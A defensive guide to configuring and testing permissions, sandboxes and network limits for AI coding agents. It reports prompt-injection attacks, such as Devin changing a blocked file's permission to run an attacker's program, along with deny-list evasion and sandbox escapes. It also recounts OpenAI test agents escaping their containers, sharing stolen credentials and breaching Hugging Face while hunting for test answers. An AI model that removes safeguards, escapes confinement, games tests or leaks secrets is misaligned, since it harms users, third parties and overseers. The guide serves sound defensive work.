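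A project can also arrive with malicious files already in it, so editors and agents ask whether the user trusts the folder. In VS Code, trusting the folder also means that tool servers defined by the project can start without another prompt. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) summarises eight flaws across seven agents that led the agents to run a command from a project's own Git settings, sometimes before the user had accepted the trust prompt.

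Anthropic and Microsoft both cited the trust prompt when they declined reports from Forever Security about the browsers built into their coding tools. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" because an agent is unusable without it (*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, 2026). Many people use an agent to find out what an unfamiliar project does. The vendors are right that nobody should trust a project they haven't reviewed, but for these users a disposable virtual machine or container is more realistic advice than reading every file first.

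### Why a git worktree is not a security boundary

Some developers give each agent its own git worktree, a second working folder attached to the same repository, which keeps the agent's edits from colliding with theirs. However, a command started in the worktree still runs under the developer's account, so it can open the original folder, the SSH keys and the cloud logins. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that a worktree doesn't separate "access to the machine or external services". The worktree also shares the repository's Git hooks by default, so a hook that the agent alters may run when the developer next works in the main folder.

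Choosing a worktree can reduce permission checks. Copilot's worktree sessions in VS Code always use the "Allow all" setting, so every tool call runs without confirmation, whereas its ordinary sessions start with manual permissions.

Some versions of Claude Code relied on a worktree file inside the project to decide whether the user had already trusted the folder. Tenable's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) reports that a malicious repository could include a false worktree file to skip the trust prompt and run its own hooks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes another worktree flaw, which let an attacker overwrite files in the user's home directory and run code outside the sandbox. Anthropic has fixed both flaws.

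A new worktree also leaves out files that Git ignores, usually including the .env file. The assistant in the NordLayer case was in a similar position when it searched the environment variables.

### Setting up the grant

The order of these steps matters, because nobody can take back a secret once the agent has read it.

1. **Expose only the project directory.** Start the agent in the project's own folder, never in the home directory or Downloads. Claude Code has a setting that makes its file tools refuse to read anything outside the working directories, in every mode. For shell commands it catches only those it recognises as reading files, so a firm limit on other programs has to come from a sandbox.
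2. **Move the secrets out first.** Replace real passwords in the project with made-up values, or with credentials for a test database that contains nothing important. Check saved approvals, instruction files and Git history too. Automatic scanners help but aren't enough, since two popular ones both missed about a fifth of the leaking settings files in Apiiro's study. If an agent has already read a live credential, cancel it and issue a new one. Keeping keys away from the agent altogether takes further measures.
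3. **Protect the files that run or set permissions.** Start with the kinds of file in the table above, including ones that don't exist yet. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks an action in every mode, which suits permission files, while a rule that always asks suits build scripts the agent sometimes has to change. Microsoft cautions that its own confirmation for sensitive edits doesn't restrict reading and may not catch changes that commands make.
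4. **Use version control for undo.** Commit all work before the agent starts, then review every changed or new file before accepting the result. Git can restore only what someone has committed, so ignored files need a separate backup. It can't recall a password that has gone to a provider or reverse a command's effects on another system.
5. **Test the limits with a dummy secret.** Invent a string that looks like a password and appears nowhere else. Put one copy in a file outside the project and another in a project file that the agent shouldn't be able to read.

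To test the limit, an operator asks the agent to read both files with each tool it has, then searches the session transcript for the string. If the string appears, the tool that returned it got past the limit, but no real data has leaked. A refusal from the model doesn't count as a pass, because the model might comply with a differently worded request. For a pass, the harness or the operating system should report that it blocked the read.

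Testing file limits on one tool isn't enough, because the agent's software may not apply them everywhere. Forever Security found that VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted local web pages in the built-in browser to their project folder, but didn't restrict the background scripts those pages could start. Opening one malicious file was enough to expose the rest of the disk, and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026, according to Help Net Security.

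In the same session, the user can test writing by asking the agent to create a harmless version of a protected file that the project doesn't have yet. This case matters because Cursor and Claude Code both missed it. Both tests are worth repeating after an update or whenever the agent gains a tool.

Some companies also plant decoy credentials that raise an alert when anyone tries to use them. In the Together AI theft, all five credentials the intruder tested were decoys from a security company. The alert comes only after a leak, but it can reveal a leak that the earlier tests missed.

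## Allowing shell commands

Once a user lets an agent run commands, the harness needs a way to decide which ones may run.

The agent's harness usually uses rules to decide whether a shell command can run. An allow rule lets a matching command run without approval, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule makes the harness stop for approval every time. All three match the text of the command, but a command's effects depend on the program it starts and the files that program reads, and the text may reveal little about either.

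### How a harness checks a command

Suppose the developer with the failing tests has allowed `npm test`, which starts the tests in many JavaScript projects. The agent requests `git status && npm test`. The first half lists the files that have changed, and `&&` tells the shell to run the second half if the first succeeds. According to Anthropic, Claude Code handles such a line roughly as follows:

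1. The harness splits the line into separate commands at symbols such as `&&`.
2. It strips certain prefixes that only change how a command runs, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`, which adds a time limit.
3. It compares each command with the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. The first match decides.
4. It runs the line without asking only if every part has permission. Here `git status` is on a built-in list of read-only commands and `npm test` matches the developer's rule, so the line runs. One part that matched a deny rule would have blocked it.

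Deny rules take precedence over allow rules, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. For example, a developer who denies every command for a cloud provider can't then allow the command that lists files there.

OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex splits a line into separate commands only when the line consists of plain words and simple joining symbols. If the line contains variables, wildcards or redirected output, Codex treats the whole script as one command, so a rule that allows a single command inside it won't approve the script. A command that matches an allow rule runs without a prompt and outside the sandbox. Codex sometimes proposes a rule itself, and OpenAI tells users to review the proposal carefully before they accept it.

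A small change in a rule's wording can allow many more commands. In Claude Code, `git log *` allows commands that read a project's history, while `git *` allows every Git command, including `git push`, which publishes code.

### Why the text is a weak guide to the effect

Different commands can do the same thing. If a developer denies `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, the agent can still get the list with `find .` or a two-line Python program. Neither contains the text that the rule blocks.

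The same command can also do different things. Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. The command `python hello.py` may only print a greeting, but if the agent rewrites the file, the same command can do anything the user's account can do.

Some ordinary utilities can start other programs too. The search tool `find` has an option that runs another program on each file it finds. In Claude Code, a rule that allows `find` in general doesn't approve searches that start programs or delete files. But Claude Code can't make an exception like this for every tool. Some developers use a tool called devbox to run commands with the right software versions, and a rule for `devbox run *` approves any command that follows `devbox run`. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`.

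The shell also rewrites a line before running it. In `echo $HOME`, it replaces `$HOME` with the location of the user's home directory, so the program receives text that was not in the original line. A harness that checks only the original line may approve a different command from the one that runs.

Anthropic's documentation says that a deny or ask rule covers the form in which the model usually writes a command but "isn't a security boundary around the program".

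### What users allow

In January 2026 the security company UpGuard (2026) published an analysis of 18,470 settings files from public GitHub repositories, of the kind in which Claude Code saves "don't ask again" approvals. The shares below are of files with a rule that lets the agent use the program with any arguments:

| Program | What it can do | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | Search for files, and start other programs | 29.0% |
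| `rm` | Delete files permanently | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Download from or send to any web address | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Publish code to a remote repository | 19.7% |
| Python | Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Node | Run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Open a bare shell | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained any deny rule. That probably understates how many developers use deny rules, because developers can also put them in a separate settings file that the whole team shares. The sample is also unusual because these files are normally private. The people who published them may be less careful than most, or working on projects where little is at stake.

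The figure for deletion is hard to reconcile with what developers say they want. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2% of respondents said they were less likely to grant permission when an agent asked to delete files. The figure and the survey cover different groups, and being less likely to agree isn't the same as refusing. But saved rules also keep applying after the original decision, so a developer who lets the agent delete one temporary file and picks the option that saves a rule may be approving later deletions that they never see.

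Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. The figures include users who don't publish their settings. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, but it doesn't say whether those are percentages of all active users or only of those with a handwritten rule. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent something close to unrestricted shell access. If they are percentages of those with a handwritten rule, about 24% of all active users did.

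Anthropic calls rules that allow interpreters such as Python "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing everything. A Python program can read files, start other commands and open network connections, all with the developer's permissions. The harness checks the line that starts Python, but its command rules don't apply to what the program does next.

The two kinds of rule differ a little when an agent makes an honest mistake. If the developer has allowed only Python, a plain delete command still brings up a prompt, and the developer may notice that the command names the wrong folder. The prompt protects much less against an overeager agent, which may try the same deletion through Python, or against planted instructions to use Python.

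Claude Code's auto mode sets aside rules this broad because they would let commands skip the approval classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. The safeguard depends on a list of programs that can run arbitrary code. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) found that the list left out a text-processing utility that can run code and comes with every common version of Linux. Chen and Lin reported the omission to Anthropic.

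### When Devin removed the block itself

An agent that runs its own shell commands can also change the conditions that blocked an earlier command. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether planted text could take over Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition. *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes what happened.

Rehberger gave Devin a GitHub issue to investigate. Text in the issue led it to a website he controlled, where it downloaded a program and tried to run it. The operating system blocked it because the file wasn't marked as executable. Devin then changed the file's permission and ran the program, which gave Rehberger remote control of the machine Devin was working on.

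The operating system worked as designed. This permission prevents accidents, and an account that controls a file can change the permission. The control failed because the agent had the authority to remove it. Programmers routinely change permissions with legitimate tools, so "permission denied" looks like one more error to fix to finish the task.

Rehberger reported the problem to Cognition in April 2025 and published it after more than 120 days without an answer about a fix. He advised blocking outgoing connections by default and having users approve sensitive operations outside the chat, where the model's behaviour can't affect the approval.

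Cognition has since added controls of both kinds. Its local version of Devin now has deny, ask and allow rules, and Cognition says shell commands need approval in the default mode. In "Smart" mode, a second model can approve routine commands, but never package installations, deletions or commands that raise the agent's privileges. "Autonomous" mode runs commands without asking and is available only inside an operating-system sandbox. A "Bypass" mode still approves everything.

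Rehberger tested Devin on a machine that Cognition hosted, where network controls matter more. Cognition's *Recent Updates* (2026) records that since July 2026, Devin has been able to ask the user for access to a blocked website during a network-restricted session. Security profiles, which let administrators set network limits for a whole organisation, became generally available in August. A profile can limit a session to listed destinations, which would have stopped the download in Rehberger's test unless his site was on the list. But *Security Profiles* notes that every restriction is optional, so customers still have to choose this limit.

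This kind of attack still works on newer models. After auto mode became Claude Code's default in August 2026, Rehberger got the agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, starting from a request to summarise a web page. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the model, Opus 5, refused to run the program he supplied, and that this refusal enabled the attack. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was as designed. Opus 5 was among the models that resisted every attack in the Trajectory Labs test.

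### Deny lists, allow lists and purpose-built tools

An operator can limit what an agent can run by blocking listed commands, allowing only listed commands, or replacing the shell with a few narrower tools.

| Approach | A command nobody thought of | Usual way it fails | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny list | Runs, or goes to an approver | Another command has the same effect | Small |
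| Allow list | Goes to an approver, or the harness refuses it | A listed command can start others | Frequent interruptions |
| Purpose-built tools | Can't run, because there is no shell | A tool runs project files or accepts unsafe options | Someone has to build each tool, and the agent can't improvise |

Deny lists have the weakest record. Chen and Lin tested 1,709 that developers had written for the agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, checking seven file operations, including reading, deleting and copying. If a list blocked at least one way of doing an operation, they assumed the developer meant to block that operation entirely. A language model then suggested other commands that might do the same thing, and the researchers ran each one in a sandbox to check it. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists meant to block it missed at least one working command.

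Chen and Lin found statistical support for two causes of the gaps. List authors overlook less popular commands, and they leave out versatile ones that the agent needs for legitimate work. Short public guides often listed the blocked operation as a normal use of the missing commands, so these weren't obscure tricks. To block file reading, an author would have to add an average of 217 more commands. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, so an attacker could afford to look for the same gaps.

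The study assumes that an attacker already controls which commands the agent requests, and it doesn't measure how often that happens. It covers only file operations, not commands that send data over the network.

Filters that come with an agent can fail in similar ways. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published in June 2026, examined eleven open-source agents and found that ten could let a dangerous command reach the shell. Three had filters that the researchers defeated because the shell changed the command after the check, and two had stricter filters with smaller gaps. The others either didn't filter commands or relied on a container that users could switch off. An attack could succeed only if the model followed planted instructions and the agent was set to run commands without approval or outside the container. The exception, Continue, works out how the shell will interpret a command before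 checking it. In its default mode, it blocked or asked about all 24 of the researchers' test commands. With automatic approval in its command-line version, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run.

An allow list is safer by default, because the harness doesn't automatically run a command that the list's author forgot. But the author still has to understand what the listed commands can do. *The Agent Security Paradox* (2026) describes a flaw that Cursor fixed in January 2026. The editor ran certain built-in shell commands without approval, although they could change settings that later programs would use. An attacker could exploit this with planted text to change the behavior of a command that the user later approved.

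The larger problem with allow lists is the work of maintaining them. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes building templates with more than 80 narrow patterns for Claude Code and adjusting them for a week. Prompts kept appearing, often for lines that joined several commands, and the developer eventually replaced the patterns with one broad allowance. This is only one developer's experience, but a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks also found that users routinely had to choose between unrestricted access to files and constant requests for approval. The review is summarised in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. A slightly broader allow list is safer than a narrow one if the narrow one leads its owner to allow everything.

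Purpose-built tools avoid some of this because they don't accept free-form commands. For example, a tool called "run the tests" might take no input. Claude Code has its own tools for reading, editing and searching files, and a deny rule that names the whole shell tool removes that tool from the list the model receives. Rewording a command can't get around this rule, because the rule doesn't depend on the command's text.

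Narrower tools limit an agent only if its shell access is removed or tightly restricted. Claude Code, for example, can restrict its web-page tool to named sites, but Anthropic warns that an agent with shell access can use other programs to reach any address.

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) explains that agent developers often build on existing utilities for searching files or using Git because that is more efficient than writing their own. If the model can supply options as well as search terms, it may be able to turn on a feature that starts another program. Trail of Bits recommends using a sandbox and keeping the values the model supplies separate from the options the tool's developer has chosen.

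Purpose-built tools are worth the effort for an agent with one predictable job, such as sorting bug reports. They are a poor fit for open-ended programming because the agent may need a command that nobody expected. An allow list is the better starting point for that work, with a few deny rules to catch likely mistakes.

### A short policy for a coding agent

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (November 2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, described what such an allow list might contain. Thakker preferred an allow list because "a coding agent will always find the command you didn't think to forbid".

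The policy below adapts Thakker's list for the agent fixing the failing tests. The agent works in a disposable environment that contains one copy of the repository and no credentials.

| Action | Decision | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the project's ordinary source files | Allow | Harness and sandbox |
| Run the project's listed build, test and formatting commands | Allow | Harness |
| Read the Git history, or commit to the agent's own branch | Allow | Harness |
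| Add a package or edit a build script | Ask | Harness |
| Change shared data or infrastructure | Ask | The system that applies the change |
| Run any other command | Ask | Harness |
| Merge changes or push to a protected branch | Deny | Code host |
| Open a file that holds secrets | Deny | Harness and sandbox |
| Gain extra privileges or change the agent's own rules | Deny | Operating system and centrally managed settings |
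| Contact any host except the internal package store and those the project needs | Deny | Firewall |

Thakker would also log every command with the agent's identity and the task behind it, and end the session when the agent reaches a limit on time or spending. The row on build scripts, which can be edited to run commands, is not from Thakker's list.

The last column matters as much as the decisions. Thakker argues that branch protection belongs in version control and network rules in the firewall, so that they hold even if the agent gets around its command policy. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, GitHub's coding agent already works this way and can push to its own branch but not directly to the main one. An organisation can also stop users from loosening the rules that stay in the harness. University of Vermont (2026) guidance on Claude Code notes that users can't override a deny rule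 in centrally managed settings.

The most important gap in this policy is the test command, which lets the agent run code it has written itself. Requiring approval for changes to build scripts makes this less likely to happen unnoticed but can't prevent it, because the agent has to edit source files to fix the tests. The protection comes from running the code in an environment that has no credentials and can contact few hosts, so that a harmful program has less to steal and fewer places to send it.

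Data can also leave through an allowed host, because a request for a web page can carry information in its address. Thakker doesn't think network rules can solve this. He prefers to require approval before an agent that has read untrusted content sends data out or does anything consequential. That would often interrupt a coding agent, since reading a single web page or a stranger's bug report would trigger the requirement.

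Packages leave a smaller security gap. A company with an internal package store can hold back new releases for review, but this doesn't help if the store automatically copies every release from the public registry. The agent can also still commit bad code to its own branch, which a reviewer has to catch.

The policy's owner should test its rules before relying on them. In OpenAI's Codex, a rule can include examples that should match and examples that shouldn't, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. Thakker recommends automated tests that try known ways around the restrictions, such as contacting a host that isn't on the allowlist or editing the agent's configuration.

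Those tests can show that a rule is too weak, but not that it is unnecessary. *Aletheia* (2026) checks for this by rerunning a task in a sandbox, each time without one of the permissions that the project's instruction files request. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. The method was designed to find malicious instruction files. It flagged all 314 in the test set and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones.

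A team could use the same idea to trim its own allow list. A permission that one task doesn't need may still be necessary for another, so before removing an allow rule, it makes sense to change it to an ask rule and see how often the prompt appears.

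## Confining commands with a sandbox and network limits

A command rule applies only before a command starts, while a sandbox limits the running process, so rewording the command doesn't get around the sandbox. The limits also apply to any programs the process starts. OpenAI explains that if the developer's test suite starts a Python program under Codex, and that program starts another, all of them run with the same reduced permissions.

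### From a user account to a virtual machine

A program opens a file or a network connection by sending the kernel a request called a system call. The forms of confinement below change which requests the kernel grants, or give the agent a different kernel.

The weakest form of sandbox is a separate user account for the agent. The kernel blocks that account from opening the developer's private files, including the SSH keys and cloud logins. But the agent's commands still use the machine's ordinary network connection, and they can open any file readable by every account.

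Operating-system rules are more precise, because they apply to one process and whatever it starts. On macOS, a system called Seatbelt takes a profile of permitted operations, and the kernel refuses the rest. Linux has several mechanisms that tools combine:

- Landlock limits which files and folders a process can use.
- Seccomp filters system calls. It can refuse the call that opens a network connection, for example.
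- Namespaces give a process a private view of the machine. A process in a new network namespace has no connection to the real network.

Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. By June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex had switched from Landlock to bubblewrap, a program that sets up namespaces, and still used seccomp. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap on Linux, and both products use Seatbelt on macOS.

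A container relies on namespaces too, but it has a complete file system of its own. The whole harness can run inside it, so the container's limits cover the file tools and tool servers as well as the shell. Programs in the container can access only the host folders mounted there. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can let a process escape. On 19 July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's test environments used a recently published Linux flaw to escape a container and gain full control of the host machine, OpenAI later reported.

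A virtual machine has its own kernel. An agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it needs another flaw in the software that runs virtual machines. Anthropic describes this as the strongest separation of the options it compares.

| Confinement | What it stops | What it shares with the host | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Opening the user's private files | Kernel, network, installed programs | Awkward sharing of project files between two accounts |
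| Operating-system rules | Writing outside listed folders, connecting by unapproved routes | Kernel, and often most readable files | Very little speed, but some tools stop working |
| Container | Seeing host files that nobody has mounted | Kernel, mounted folders | An image to build and keep up to date |
| Virtual machine | Attacking the host's kernel directly | Hardware, mounted folders, connected network services | More memory and disk space, slower start |

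Stronger isolation helps only if people don't undo it with permissive settings. For example, a virtual machine that mounts the developer's home directory and has unrestricted network access protects the SSH keys less well than a simple command sandbox that blocks access to them.

### What Claude Code and Codex confine by default

Unlike Codex's sandbox, Claude Code's is off by default. The table compares the local versions of both tools, with Claude Code's sandbox turned on for every row except the first.

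| | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first launch | Off | On |
| Where commands can write | Working folder and a temporary folder | Workspace and temporary folders |
| What commands can read | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| Network | No hosts until the user or the classifier approves one | Off |
| Running directly on Windows | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |

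In both products, a sandboxed test suite can read the developer's SSH keys, and the network limit keeps those keys from leaving the laptop. Approving even one host creates a possible way to send out any file that the user hasn't blocked the command from reading. Anthropic provides settings to block reading but no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users have to name the files and variables themselves.

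Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The file tools, web tools, tool servers and hooks run outside it. If a program the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can request a retry outside it. An allow rule that matches the command approves this retry without prompting the user, so a rule that someone saved to avoid interruptions may also let the command leave the sandbox. Both fallbacks can be turned off in the settings, and an administrator can enforce this for all users.

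If a Codex user turns on network access for commands, those commands can connect to anything unless the user also enables a proxy, a program that relays network requests and can filter them. The proxy is off by default. The hosted version, Codex cloud, first runs a setup phase that can use the network and any secrets to install what the project needs. It then removes the secrets before starting the agent, which works offline unless someone has allowed internet access.

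Anthropic doesn't require isolation for Claude Code's auto mode, but it tells users who turn off permission checks to run the whole agent process in a container, a virtual machine or something similar. It also warns that the command sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work in either mode. Given Rehberger's successful attack on auto mode, a container is worth the trouble for any unattended agent that reads the open web.

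### Default-deny egress and approved destinations

Under default-deny egress, the agent's commands can connect only to destinations on a list. Claude Code's sandbox enforces this on Linux by blocking the command's direct network access, so it can connect only through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested host name against the list.

The list of allowed hosts starts empty. When a command needs a new host, the user can approve that host for the session or permanently. In auto mode, the model names the hosts that a command needs, the classifier reviews them along with the command, and the approval lasts only until the command ends. If the user has turned off all permission checks, connections to unlisted hosts are allowed unless a stricter setting locks the list.

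An attacker can still steal data through an approved destination. Suppose the developer approves github.com so that the tests can download a library. Text planted in a bug report could lead the agent to upload an SSH key to a github.com repository that the attacker owns. The proxy would allow the connection because the host name is approved. Anthropic's proxy also doesn't decrypt traffic by default. It relies on the host name the command gives, so code inside the sandbox may be able to give an approved name while connecting to another site.

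An organisation that needs tighter control can run a proxy that decrypts traffic and checks the account or repository as well as the host. It can also attach credentials to requests, so that the agent never holds them. Network limits should also cover internal addresses, because many cloud servers have a local address that provides credentials to programs on the machine. Claude Code's proxy refuses host names that resolve to this address, and Codex's proxy blocks local and private addresses by default.

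Strict egress control is inconvenient, which can lead users to undo it. Most database drivers ignore the proxy, so they can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to an approved host. A developer whose tests need a database may exclude the test script from the sandbox. The script then runs with the developer's full access, and the agent can edit it. Running a test database inside the same container avoids the problem, because the tests no longer need to connect to an outside host.

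### Four failures that NVIDIA kept finding

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, draws on six months of tests by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. When an agent proved exploitable, the team usually found one or more of the same four failures:

- Nobody had restricted who could use the agent. Some agents held the credentials of individual users but took requests from anyone on the internal network.
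- The agent had tools that could run arbitrary code. A shell is the obvious one, but the ability to write files often led to the same result.
- Nothing limited outgoing network connections.
- The agent could read secrets in plain text, often in environment variables or in files where command-line tools had stored them.

Default-deny egress kept the testers from connecting directly to the machine, so they had to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. But they still got several agents to reveal credentials in the chat by asking for a little more each time. A network rule can't stop this, because the agent needs the chat to do its job. NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping long-lived secrets out of the agent's reach.

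The team most often found agents protected by a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that told them to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model to judge inputs or outputs. Testers regularly got agents to comply by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. A firewall, by contrast, applies the same rules however persuasively a request is worded. NVIDIA argues that the first line of defence has to be outside the model, where the agent can't change it.

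One of the sandboxes NVIDIA recommends is its own product, OpenShell, so the company has an interest in the conclusion. Most of the agents it tested were connected to a workplace chat. The first failure matters less on a laptop that only one person uses, but the argument about persuasion applies in both settings.

### Safe decisions that leak secrets together

A build pipeline automatically builds, tests and sometimes publishes software when someone proposes a change. Many pipelines now include an agent to review code or sort bug reports. The pipelines often hold secrets, and on a public project anyone can open an issue for the agent to read. In *Black Hat 2026*, Underhill (2026) reported flaws in three companies' agents that an attacker could exploit with a single GitHub issue.

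Elad Meged of the security company Novee found the flaws by testing the vendors' own repositories. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, a different trust decision failed in each product:

- **Claude Code Action**, which runs Claude Code in GitHub's pipelines: the harness approved a command because it looked safe, and the pipeline published the output by default. Anthropic fixed each flaw that Meged reported and paid him a bounty each time. In the final round he could still recover secrets, with no connection to an outside server.
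- **Gemini CLI**, Google's command-line agent: the operator had set a restriction, but the harness didn't enforce it when the command ran. Google's advisory has the highest possible severity score, 10.0, and describes the change as an update to the trust model.
- **Codex**: one stage of a pipeline left files in a shared workspace, and the next stage treated them as trusted. The sandbox protected only the locations its designers had listed.

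Meged says some vendors have made meaningful improvements since his reports. He thinks the underlying mistake is to decide early that something is safe and never check again. For example, a command that only reads a password is harmless until another step posts the password publicly.

The same problem affects agents on a laptop. Pillar Security tested Cursor, Codex and two Google agents, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, over several months. Each agent stayed inside its sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Vendors issued patches, though Google downgraded the two findings about its products.

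A pipeline should split the work between two jobs. The first can read an issue filed by a stranger but has no access to secrets. The second has the secrets and should accept only a narrow result from the first, such as a label from a fixed list.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI built its isolated test environment partly so that models could attempt cyberattacks safely. One of the tests, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to see the models' full ability. Each run had its own container and no direct internet connection. In July 2026, agents in these tests escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI explained how the isolation failed in a technical report.

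The containers needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them contact an internal package store, which ran on Artifactory. The store could fetch files from the internet. Many runs shared one credential for it, and from May onwards agents used the store to leave notes for one another. On 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the public internet.

The agents were looking for answers to the test, and no attacker directed them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes were among those 198. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions.

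On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the site, and shared them with other agents. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production servers, take full control of at least one machine and download four private code repositories.

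OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this:

- On 26 May, agents got onto the internet through the package store. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new runs. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

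Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, while investigating a 19 July alert about unusual activity in its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents had also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors.

OpenAI also asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to independently analyze events, but only those between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings and late detection therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own report.

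OpenAI stopped the tests and removed the package store from the environment. It then announced longer-term changes:

- High-risk code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two independent layers limit its network access, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster of machines. Neither direct connections nor other services may give it open access to the internet.
- Technical controls stop a workload from changing its own network limits.
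- Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. If the staff they alert can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It made this judgement in hindsight, and staff did receive an alert in June but let the run continue.

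Agents that customers use have protections that these models lacked. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the standard Codex harness and system prompt could cut attempts to break into outside infrastructure to less than 1% of their earlier rate, so instructions to the model help. But these experiments measured what agents do when left to pursue a task, and operators also have to plan for people like NVIDIA's testers, who kept trying new approaches until one worked.

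The incident matters to ordinary companies because Thakker's command policy makes the same exception OpenAI did, for an internal package store. The exception is reasonable, since an agent that can't install packages can't do much programming, but it makes the store part of the sandbox's boundary. The store should therefore fetch only from named public registries, give each agent its own read-only credential, and prevent agents from leaving files there for one another.

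### Checklist for testing a sandbox

An operator should run these tests with dummy data, in the environment the agent will actually use.

1. Ask the agent to create a harmless file just outside the folders it may write to. The operating system should refuse. In Claude Code, the request has to go through the agent, because commands that the user types usually run outside the sandbox.
2. Start the agent on a machine that lacks a program the sandbox needs. The harness should stop with an error. If it carries on, the sandbox is optional.
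3. Repeat the dummy-secret test for file access with the sandbox on, and add a dummy secret in an environment variable. If a command finds either one, move the real secrets or block access to them.
4. Run the file and network tests through the agent's other tools as well, including tool servers and web tools.
5. Try to reach an unlisted website, by name and by numerical address, and then another machine on the internal network. All three attempts should fail.
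6. For each approved destination, write down whether the agent can upload there, who could read the upload, and whether the service can fetch things from elsewhere. If strangers can read what it uploads, treat the destination as a way out.
7. Trigger a refusal and watch what happens next. Check whether the agent can retry outside the sandbox, and whether an old allow rule approves the retry without a prompt.
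8. Have the agent try to change its own limits. Include settings folders that don't exist yet, because OpenAI's documentation describes two of Codex's as protected when they exist.
9. Trace everything the agent produces to the next program or person that uses it. Look for files that run automatically, output that becomes public, and later stages with more access than the agent has.
10. Confirm that a blocked attempt reaches someone who has the authority to stop the agent, and have that person stop a test run.

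Any change to the sandbox, its approved destinations or the services it can reach calls for the same tests again.

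## Choosing which actions need approval, and from whom

A sandbox blocks every action outside its limits, including some that the agent needs to do its job. An agent fixing a test may need to download a package from an unapproved host or push its finished branch to the code host. For years, the user decided whether to allow each of these actions by answering a prompt. Since early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered a second model that decides instead.

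### What people catch at a prompt

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern routine commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they do object when the question seems worth reading.

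People who answer dozens of similar approval requests a day tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Some also disable the requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

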